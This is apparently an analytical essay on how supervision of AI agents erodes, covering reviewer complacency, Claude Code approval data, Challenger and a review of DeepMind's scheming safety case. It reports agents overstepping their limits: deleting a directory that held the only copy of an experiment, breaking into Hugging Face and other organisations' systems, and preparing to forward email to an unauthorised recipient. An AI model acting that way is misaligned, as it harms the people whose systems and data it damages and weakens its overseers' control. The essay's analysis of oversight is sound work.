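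In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on majority votes over maths problems. The vote was right on about 70 percent of the problems and did not improve. The share of individual rewards that were correct fell from near 95 percent to about 80.

Rewards can be more accurate than the votes behind them because most wrong answers can still go unrewarded when the vote is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are right, 10 percent share the most popular wrong answer, and 85 percent are scattered among other wrong answers. The vote is wrong, but 85 percent of the answers correctly go unrewarded. This protection weakens as training makes the answers more alike, because the popular wrong answer takes up more of the sample and a larger share of the rewards is wrong.

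The model's average score on four tests still rose from 27.4 to 33.1 percent, and the score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 27.7 to 41.1 percent. Most of the votes were right, so most of what the models learned was right too. Training a model on its own votes can therefore raise its average score while reinforcing particular errors.

Pan and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model as a checker. It learned to tell solutions that reached the majority answer from solutions that reached a rare one, and the program then dropped any training problem on which the checker rejected most of the majority solutions. This raised the accuracy of the labels from about 75 to 88 percent. The method used no outside answers, which seems to contradict the argument that a wrong majority can't be detected from within. But the checker read the reasoning, which a vote ignores, so it could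 catch errors that left some trace there. By the end it rejected nearly half of the wrong solutions and about 5 percent of the right ones.

When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier method for training a checker, the checker learned to reject everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of collapse. Several methods that train without an answer key made models more accurate at first and then sharply less so. As this happened, the models' answers became less varied, until they gave the same final answer to different problems. A model that answers 7 to every problem gets a perfect score by the vote because its answers always agree with each other.

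Ye and colleagues avoided the collapse by blocking the training signal on the words of the final answer, so that the model could earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 43.3 percent across nine tests, close to the 43.9 percent it reached when trained with an answer key. Plain majority voting reached 41.4 percent, but only because Ye and colleagues used accuracy on a separate set of problems to choose the best version from before the collapse. That choice required an answer key, which some early self-correction studies also used to decide when to stop reviewing.

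### Model collapse

An older worry was about training models on text that earlier models had written. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text.

A program could estimate the mean and variance of some data from 100 examples, generate 100 new examples from those estimates, and repeat the process with the new examples. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each round. That change is too small to notice in any one round, but after 100 rounds the expected variance is only 37 percent of the original.

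This result depends on throwing away the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually add generated data to what they already have. In their experiments, models trained on the growing mixture did not collapse, and in a simple mathematical model the error stayed below a fixed limit however many rounds of training there were.

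Keeping real data therefore prevents much of the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described, and there is little reason to expect such collapse alone to ruin future models. Keeping real data helps less when a majority vote is wrong, because the data can correct a wrong answer only if they contain evidence about that question. A library of genuine invoices would keep the invoice assistant's writing realistic, but the assistant would not learn about the March discount from it.

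### The growth in task length

The tasks that agents can complete have grown longer very quickly, which could not have happened if errors always fed on themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures this growth with a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

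The exact figures are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few tasks that long. Estimates of the growth rate also vary. In January METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

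Even so, the trend is strong evidence against the idea that errors inevitably accumulate until agents fail. Under the constant-rate formula, an increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours means that task-ruining errors have become about 200 times rarer per hour of human work. Models may be making fewer mistakes, repairing more of them, or making more that don't matter. Sinha and colleagues' test supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, which corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

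A 50 percent horizon also means half the attempts at tasks of that length fail. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of about 14 minutes at 99 percent. A firm that wants to stop checking its assistant needs reliability closer to 99 percent.

For supervision, the visibility of failures matters even more. METR can count them because its tasks come with a way to score the result, an outside check that the bookkeeper doesn't have. A 90 percent success rate is easy to tolerate if the other 10 percent end in an error message, but much harder if they end in a normal-looking report. Most of Rahman and colleagues' failed runs ended without any sign of trouble.

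A passing score can also hide damage. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to look for unsafe actions in all the runs, including those scored as solved. The judges found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary for the task and three quarters irreversible. In one run that passed, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

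Most benchmark tasks start from a clean copy of the files and end when the agent submits its work, so errors from one task don't carry over to the next. The invoice assistant starts each month with the ledger it finished the month before. It could therefore score well on tests of single tasks even if they fail to detect an overpayment it has been copying since March.

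## Why human reviewers come to check less

The bookkeeper stopped checking invoices because the checks no longer turned up mistakes. This is a common reason to cut a review, and often a good one. But a review can find fewer mistakes because people check fewer tasks or check them less carefully, even if the number of mistakes hasn't changed.

### A review that shrinks as errors grow

Suppose a team has an AI system do 10,000 tasks a month. The team reviews 5 percent of them, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the tasks they read. Whenever they find fewer than five errors in a month, the team halves the share it reviews. Meanwhile the system's error rate rises from 1 percent to 2 and then 4. On average, this is what happens:

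| Month | Error rate | Tasks reviewed | Errors found | Found per 100 reviewed | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 500 | 4 | 0.8 | 96 |
| 2 | 2% | 250 | 4 | 1.6 | 196 |
| 3 | 4% | 125 | 4 | 3.2 | 396 |

The team finds four errors every month because the error rate doubles each month while the sample halves. Meanwhile, the number of errors it misses roughly quadruples.

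The team could see the rise by dividing the errors found by the tasks reviewed, since it already has both numbers. But the result becomes less certain as the sample shrinks. For four errors in 500 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.0 errors per 100 tasks. For four in 125, it runs from 0.9 to 8.0. The intervals overlap so much that the team could still attribute the increase to chance. If it had kept reading 500 tasks, it would have found about 16 errors in the third month, which is hard to explain by chance.

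A better rule would halve the review only when the team finds fewer than one error per 100 tasks. On average, that would stop the cuts in the second month. But the team would still have about a one in four chance of finding two errors or fewer in a sample of 250 tasks, and it would then halve its review again.

The original rule also never increases the amount of review. If the error rate stayed at 4 percent in the fourth month, the team would read about 62 tasks and find two errors, which would look like an improvement.

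Like a checker's flag rate, the number of errors reviewers find also falls when they miss some. If tired reviewers caught only 40 percent of the errors they read, they would find four of the ten errors in 500 tasks with a 2 percent error rate. The team would then cut back on review because its reviewers had missed errors.

Few teams would write down such a rule, but they can easily act as if they had one. At a 1 percent error rate, reviewers read 125 tasks for every error they find. At five minutes a task, that is more than ten hours of work per error, and a manager with other uses for those hours will be tempted to cut review time.

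### How people supervise a coding agent

Some of the best data on how people supervise AI agents at work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the agents that customers build on its Claude models. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but for customers' agents they could see only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and they sampled 998,481 of those. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so they used a Claude model to classify it.

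By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. If a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, they interrupted about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

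Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In customers' agents, people took some part in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper limits because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

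Very long turns also became longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so growing trust may have contributed. Most turns were far shorter, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users direct their attention better because they no longer focus on harmless commands.

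A later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives this reading some support. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from people who seemed to be novices in the subject, and about 12 per prompt from experts. Novices' sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people of intermediate skill or above. The people who delegated more per prompt therefore also got better results.

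That study counts work as successful if it looks right by the end of the session. It can't show whether the code failed later, so work containing errors that both the user and the tests missed would still count as a success for the user.

The same figures also fit a decline in supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run without stepping in. Interruptions per turn can also rise simply because turns contain more actions. If a new user's turn had five actions and an experienced user's had 12, the rates of 5 and 9 percent would mean 1 interruption per 100 actions for the new user and 0.75 for the experienced one. This is only an illustration, because the action counts come from the later study, which sorted people by knowledge of the subject rather than by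 time spent with the tool.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Another weakness of comparing new users with experienced ones is that the two groups may differ in more than experience. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start or given it harder tasks.

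Both interpretations remain possible because the data cover how often people step in but not how many errors they miss. To decide between them, researchers would have to follow the same people over several months and put known errors into tasks of equal difficulty. Supervision would have become better targeted if users approved fewer steps by hand after 750 sessions than after ten but still caught as many errors, and it would have declined if they caught fewer.

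### When the agent asks

Anthropic also found that the agent stopped to consult users more often than they interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent, it asked for approval or confirmation.

These questions can replace some human checking, but only when the agent recognises that it might be wrong. The invoice assistant had no reason to ask about a discount missing from its table. In Lee's handwriting test, most models were no more confident when right than when wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

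### What people approve

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

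A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. That rate would be exactly right if 3 percent of commands deserved a refusal. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything.

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

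A fall from 17 to 5 percent would mean that reviewers catch about 70 percent fewer dangerous commands, even if the agent behaved no differently. The more obvious explanation is fatigue, but the fall could also reflect differences between testers. Those who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so the testers who reached the later prompts may have been less careful from the beginning. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own product.

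In that product, auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since 14 August.

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Some of the commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

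Replacing a tired human with a classifier may therefore improve safety for this kind of error. But some errors are less obvious than a command that deletes a database. A mistaken payment at list price, for example, looks like any other payment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What psychologists learned from older machines

Researchers studied inattentive supervisors in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job usually leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes both tasks harder. People can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't practise, so an operator who has only watched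 for years may be least able to act in an emergency.

Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of automated plants still had skills from running them by hand, but the next generation would not. The bookkeeper is like those first operators. She knows how to check an invoice because she did it for years, but someone hired in October to read the summaries might never learn how.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on *automation complacency*, in which people miss a machine's failures because they monitor it too little. Complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. Both experts and beginners are prone to it, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

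Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do takes attention away from the one that seems to be going well. If nothing bad happens, the habit gets stronger, which Parasuraman and Manzey compare to "learned carelessness". This can happen even to someone who isn't lazy, since a bookkeeper who has to chase customers for late payments while the assistant pays suppliers has good reason to spend her time on the customers.

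Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). When machines took over more of a task, people generally performed better and had less to do as long as the machine worked. When it failed, they performed worse than people who'd had less automation, and they tended to know less about what was going on. The harm was most likely once a machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

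AI agents choose their own actions, so they fall on the riskier side of that line. The experiments used older kinds of automation, though. An agent that can explain its situation in plain language might make it easier for a person to take over, but it might also make the person feel better informed than they are.

### Doctors who worked with AI

Complacency and loss of skill can lead reviewers to miss the same errors, but a complacent reviewer may recover after a break, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. The most cited evidence that working with AI makes people worse at doing a job without it comes from medicine, and it shows how hard it is to tell complacency from loss of skill.

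Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system on some days and not on others in late 2021. The system marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

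The two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that there are no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. She also finds it unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this study.

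Two other results from the study make the decline harder to interpret. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than the 28.4 percent they found before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload would explain why both later rates, with and without AI, were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that using AI had made the doctors worse without it and so made its benefit look larger in earlier trials.

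Other studies suggest the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, though the study followed only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate study, calls that study's result a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

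Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

### Whether supervising agents wears down the supervisor

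*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it well. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts to approve them by rules of thumb. The user also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake.

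Some evidence from people's use of agents supports the point about attention. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts let errors through, but the developers may still have had the skill to find them.

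Most of the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from work other than supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. This does not show that a programmer who has supervised agents for a year has become worse at finding bugs. Their position paper contains no new data and describes no experiment that tested the same people before and after months of supervising an agent.

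Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Half of a group of programmers would work with an agent for six months and the other half without one. After a good rest, both groups would look for the same known errors without AI. If the agent users found fewer, tiredness couldn't be the reason, and a loss of skill would become a much more likely one.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. The first reply is stronger, because following a long chain of actions is harder than judging a page. But even if both replies are right, people could still learn which actions need their attention, as Anthropic thinks its experienced users already have.

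If agents do erode their users' expertise, they also become less useful. In Anthropic's study, experts still reached a verified success in 15 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4 percent for novices. But the study compared different people, so it can't show whether anyone's expertise grew or shrank as they used agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor supervision could affect training. Tired users approve whatever is easy to approve. If developers treat approval as a sign that the agent did well, training would reward confident summaries and plans that are quick to skim, even if nobody intended this. Users would then be even less likely to read carefully, and their approvals would become still less informative. In the thermostat analogy, approval is the sensor reading, and its bias grows as users get more tired.

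Parts of this loop are well established. Developers train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people placed more trust in models that flattered them more. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop only as a possibility. Confirming it would require showing that an agent trained on approvals from tired users becomes harder to supervise than one trained on approvals from alert users.

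To detect failing review, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. In the worked model, the team could notice from these signs that its reviewers might be catching 40 percent of errors rather than 80, which the monthly count would not show. Such tracking is also workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the page open longer.

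## How organisations cut supervision and how late they notice failures

An organisation can lose supervision even if all its reviewers stay alert. Managers decide how many reviewers to employ, how long a check may take and which checks to drop, usually under pressure to save money. Researchers who study accidents in shipping, aviation and spaceflight have described how such savings accumulate and why the people who make them see no sign of danger.

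### Savings that seem to cost nothing

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes everyday work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload staff can't bear, and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to work so they aren't overloaded. Both push the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day, so they keep discovering cheaper and easier methods, and over time their practice will very likely move towards that boundary.

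Organisations often can't see how close they are to an accident. Hazardous systems usually have several safeguards, so if one stops working, the others still prevent an accident. Suppose a process runs 1,000 times a year and has three independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. All three fail together about once in 1,000 years. If a manager drops one to save money, the expected rate rises to one accident in ten years, but there is still a 74 percent chance that the next three years pass without one. If they do, the safeguard looks unnecessary. If another manager drops a second safeguard for the same reason, the process will have about ten accidents a year.

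The two managers may not know about each other. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew each tried to save money or time in their own area. Together they made the ship less stable and its departures more hurried, but nobody in daily operations could see how all these decisions combined.

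Rasmussen treats safety management as a feedback loop and warns that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Many organisations measure safety by counting accidents. In the example with three safeguards, that count would probably stay at zero for years after the first cut, even though the risk had risen a hundredfold.

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *Drift into Failure* (2011) that people judge each change against the previous one, so no single step looks large. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A screw that moved part of the tail had worn out for lack of grease. The interval between greasings had grown in stages from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550, with the regulator's approval. Five increases of about 53 percent each would produce that change.

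### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a main one and a backup, and putty to shield them from heat. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings.

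In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident followed the joint's history flight by flight. These were some of the main steps:

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring, the first such damage in flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once pressure bent the joint | Stopped classing the joint as having a reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
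| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two main rings on one flight | Accepted that later flights might have some damage too |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed main rings and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, a main ring had never sealed, and gas had damaged its backup | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

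Until the 1984 decision, any damage to a ring was a departure from the design. Afterwards, damage below 0.090 inches counted as normal, because Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most that much, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Each flight that returned with less damage than the limit seemed to confirm it.

The ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, said the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one never had. Because the ring came from a joint at the rocket's nozzle, he did not impose the constraint on the joints between the booster's segments. One of those joints later failed and destroyed *Challenger*. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, told him that if the analysis was wrong for one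 kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other.

Managers higher up knew less. In February 1985 the top-level review received a single reference to the damage, describing it as acceptable partly because of "redundancy". NASA had formally stopped relying on the backup ring more than two years earlier.

The check on the seals caused part of the trouble. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to see whether it leaked. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad seal. At high pressure, the air blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas at the ring. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Managers knew that the check could cause damage,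 but they kept the higher pressure because it made the test more reliable.

There were also clear warnings. In 1985 Thiokol tested how well a compressed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring stayed in contact, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not regained contact after ten minutes. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. On the morning of the last launch the joint was at about 31 degrees. Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees, but its managers then overruled their engineers. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision knew about neither that advice nor the recent trouble with the rings.

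The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would be more than one in three.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and named the process the *normalization of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the term describes how departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan concluded that managers had not knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Their own analysis of the damage and the success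 of later flights had convinced the engineers that it was safe to continue.

This makes drift much harder to recognise while it is happening. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons the warnings looked harmless at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Many other parts had faults on every mission, and NASA did stop flying to fix those it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct.

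The inspection results support her. Inspectors found the deepest damage ever recorded on a main ring between booster segments after the second flight. They found none in those joints after the next seven flights, although they could not inspect the boosters from one of them, which were lost at sea. An engineer who plotted the depth of damage in those joints would not have seen a steady increase before the disaster.

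Accident research also has a selection problem, because it starts from accidents. Suppose 1,000 organisations relax a check and ten of them later have an accident. Someone who studies only those ten will find drift in every one, even though just 1 percent of the organisations that drifted had an accident. To find out how dangerous drift is, researchers would also have to study the 990 that relaxed the same check and had no accident. Rasmussen, Vaughan and Dekker explain convincingly how drift can cause an accident, but their cases can't show how often it does.

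The loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 is some evidence that the pattern is real. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had the damaged rings. Vaughan worked on the staff of the investigation, which found that the two accidents had largely similar organisational causes. After *Challenger*, NASA had improved how it tracked faults and let engineers into more of its reviews, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Although NASA knew the lesson of *Challenger*, it failed to recognise the same mistake in a different part of the shuttle.

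### AI developers and the companies that use agents

The most direct description of drift at an AI developer is a projection in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it was not good enough at avoiding detection or understanding its own situation.

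The reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that needed neither ability, and one was over-reliance. A team first gives the model low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation. The model does them well, so the team gives it harder jobs and checks less. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and nobody understands the code well enough to tell when something is wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this a functional loss of control, and it can happen even if the model does exactly what its developers want.

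They consider this route "highly plausible" without strong countermeasures, and give low to moderate plausibility to the routes in which a misaligned model deliberately weakens the company's safeguards. But they brainstormed the scenario and supported it with the record of other industries. DeepMind clarified one claim before the review and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no detailed account of how the company supervises its models internally. Their paper is therefore not evidence that DeepMind has cut its supervision. The changes observed at a developer are more modest, such as the fall in human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff.

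Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also found a weakness in the text of DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. A company could keep relying on such a case after the system had changed, much as NASA kept citing a backup ring that it no longer counted on.

Surveys suggest that companies using agents are delegating quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Eighty-four percent said they could see how AI systems use their data, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered every question, at least 21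 percent have removed an approval step and can't audit every action their agents take.

ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes another October survey, of more than 380 security and technology professionals. In it, 12.5 percent said they could consistently trace everything their agents had done, from the first instruction to the result. More than 60 percent thought it would take hours or days to reconstruct what one agent did the day before. Only 17.5 percent could stop a misbehaving agent automatically. Half had confirmed or suspected at least one unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year.

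Both surveys deserve some skepticism. The second comes from Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, which sells protection against the problems it asked about. Help Net Security does not name the sponsor of the first, but the only expert it quotes is an executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits what computer systems can connect to. Both surveys also rely on managers' opinions of their own companies, and the second counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

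Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that 70 percent of companies are gradually losing control. A firm may have dropped an approval because the agent had proved reliable, or replaced it with a better check. The gap between 84 and 49 percent is more worrying, because it suggests that many managers feel better informed than their records justify.

### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

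Several incidents disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how quickly developers notice when agents go beyond their limits:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 19 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July at the latest | 30 July, from Anthropic |
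| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 entered an outside system during a test | Probably before the model's release in February | Anthropic, by early September at the latest | Early September, from Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent prepared to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never did so | A few weeks before disclosure | OpenAI, by 18 November at the latest | 18 November, from OpenAI |

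METR's independent investigation (August 2026) found that hundreds of agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only six days after the attack had ended, three days after Hugging Face had detected the break-in itself and announced it. The next day, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's first suspicion come from the Hindustan Times, as does the account of the November disclosure.

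Anthropic's delays are harder to measure. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the first three breaches happened in tests dating back to April, so up to four months passed between the earliest of them and the announcement. Anthropic may have noticed much sooner and spent part of that time investigating. Reuters reported the fourth breach in September.

These incidents were mostly sudden, active failures. In each case an agent exceeded its limits, usually within a single test, and did not need a long decline in supervision to do so. The incidents show that a developer can take days or longer to notice a serious failure, but they are not evidence that gradual drift occurs.

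The cause of Anthropic's breaches has something in common with Rasmussen's account. According to the Hindustan Times, the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. The barrier that should have separated the tests from real systems was missing, but a test in which the model never tried to reach those systems would have looked normal.

It is unclear whether people would notice a gradual failure sooner or later than these break-ins. Vaughan points out that a gradual decline gives an organisation more opportunities to step in, and NASA had more than four years between the first damaged O-ring and the accident. But the victim of a break-in has a reason to investigate, while the supplier that receives the invoice firm's overpayments gains by staying quiet.

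## Arguments that small delegations add up to a loss of human control

An invoice assistant that overpays one supplier poses little threat to human control. The wider claim is that millions of such delegations, each sensible by itself, could together leave people unable to steer their economies, governments and cultures. Nobody has seen this happen, so the claim rests on arguments, and some of their premises are much stronger than others.

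### Machines that are too fast, or that chase the wrong measure

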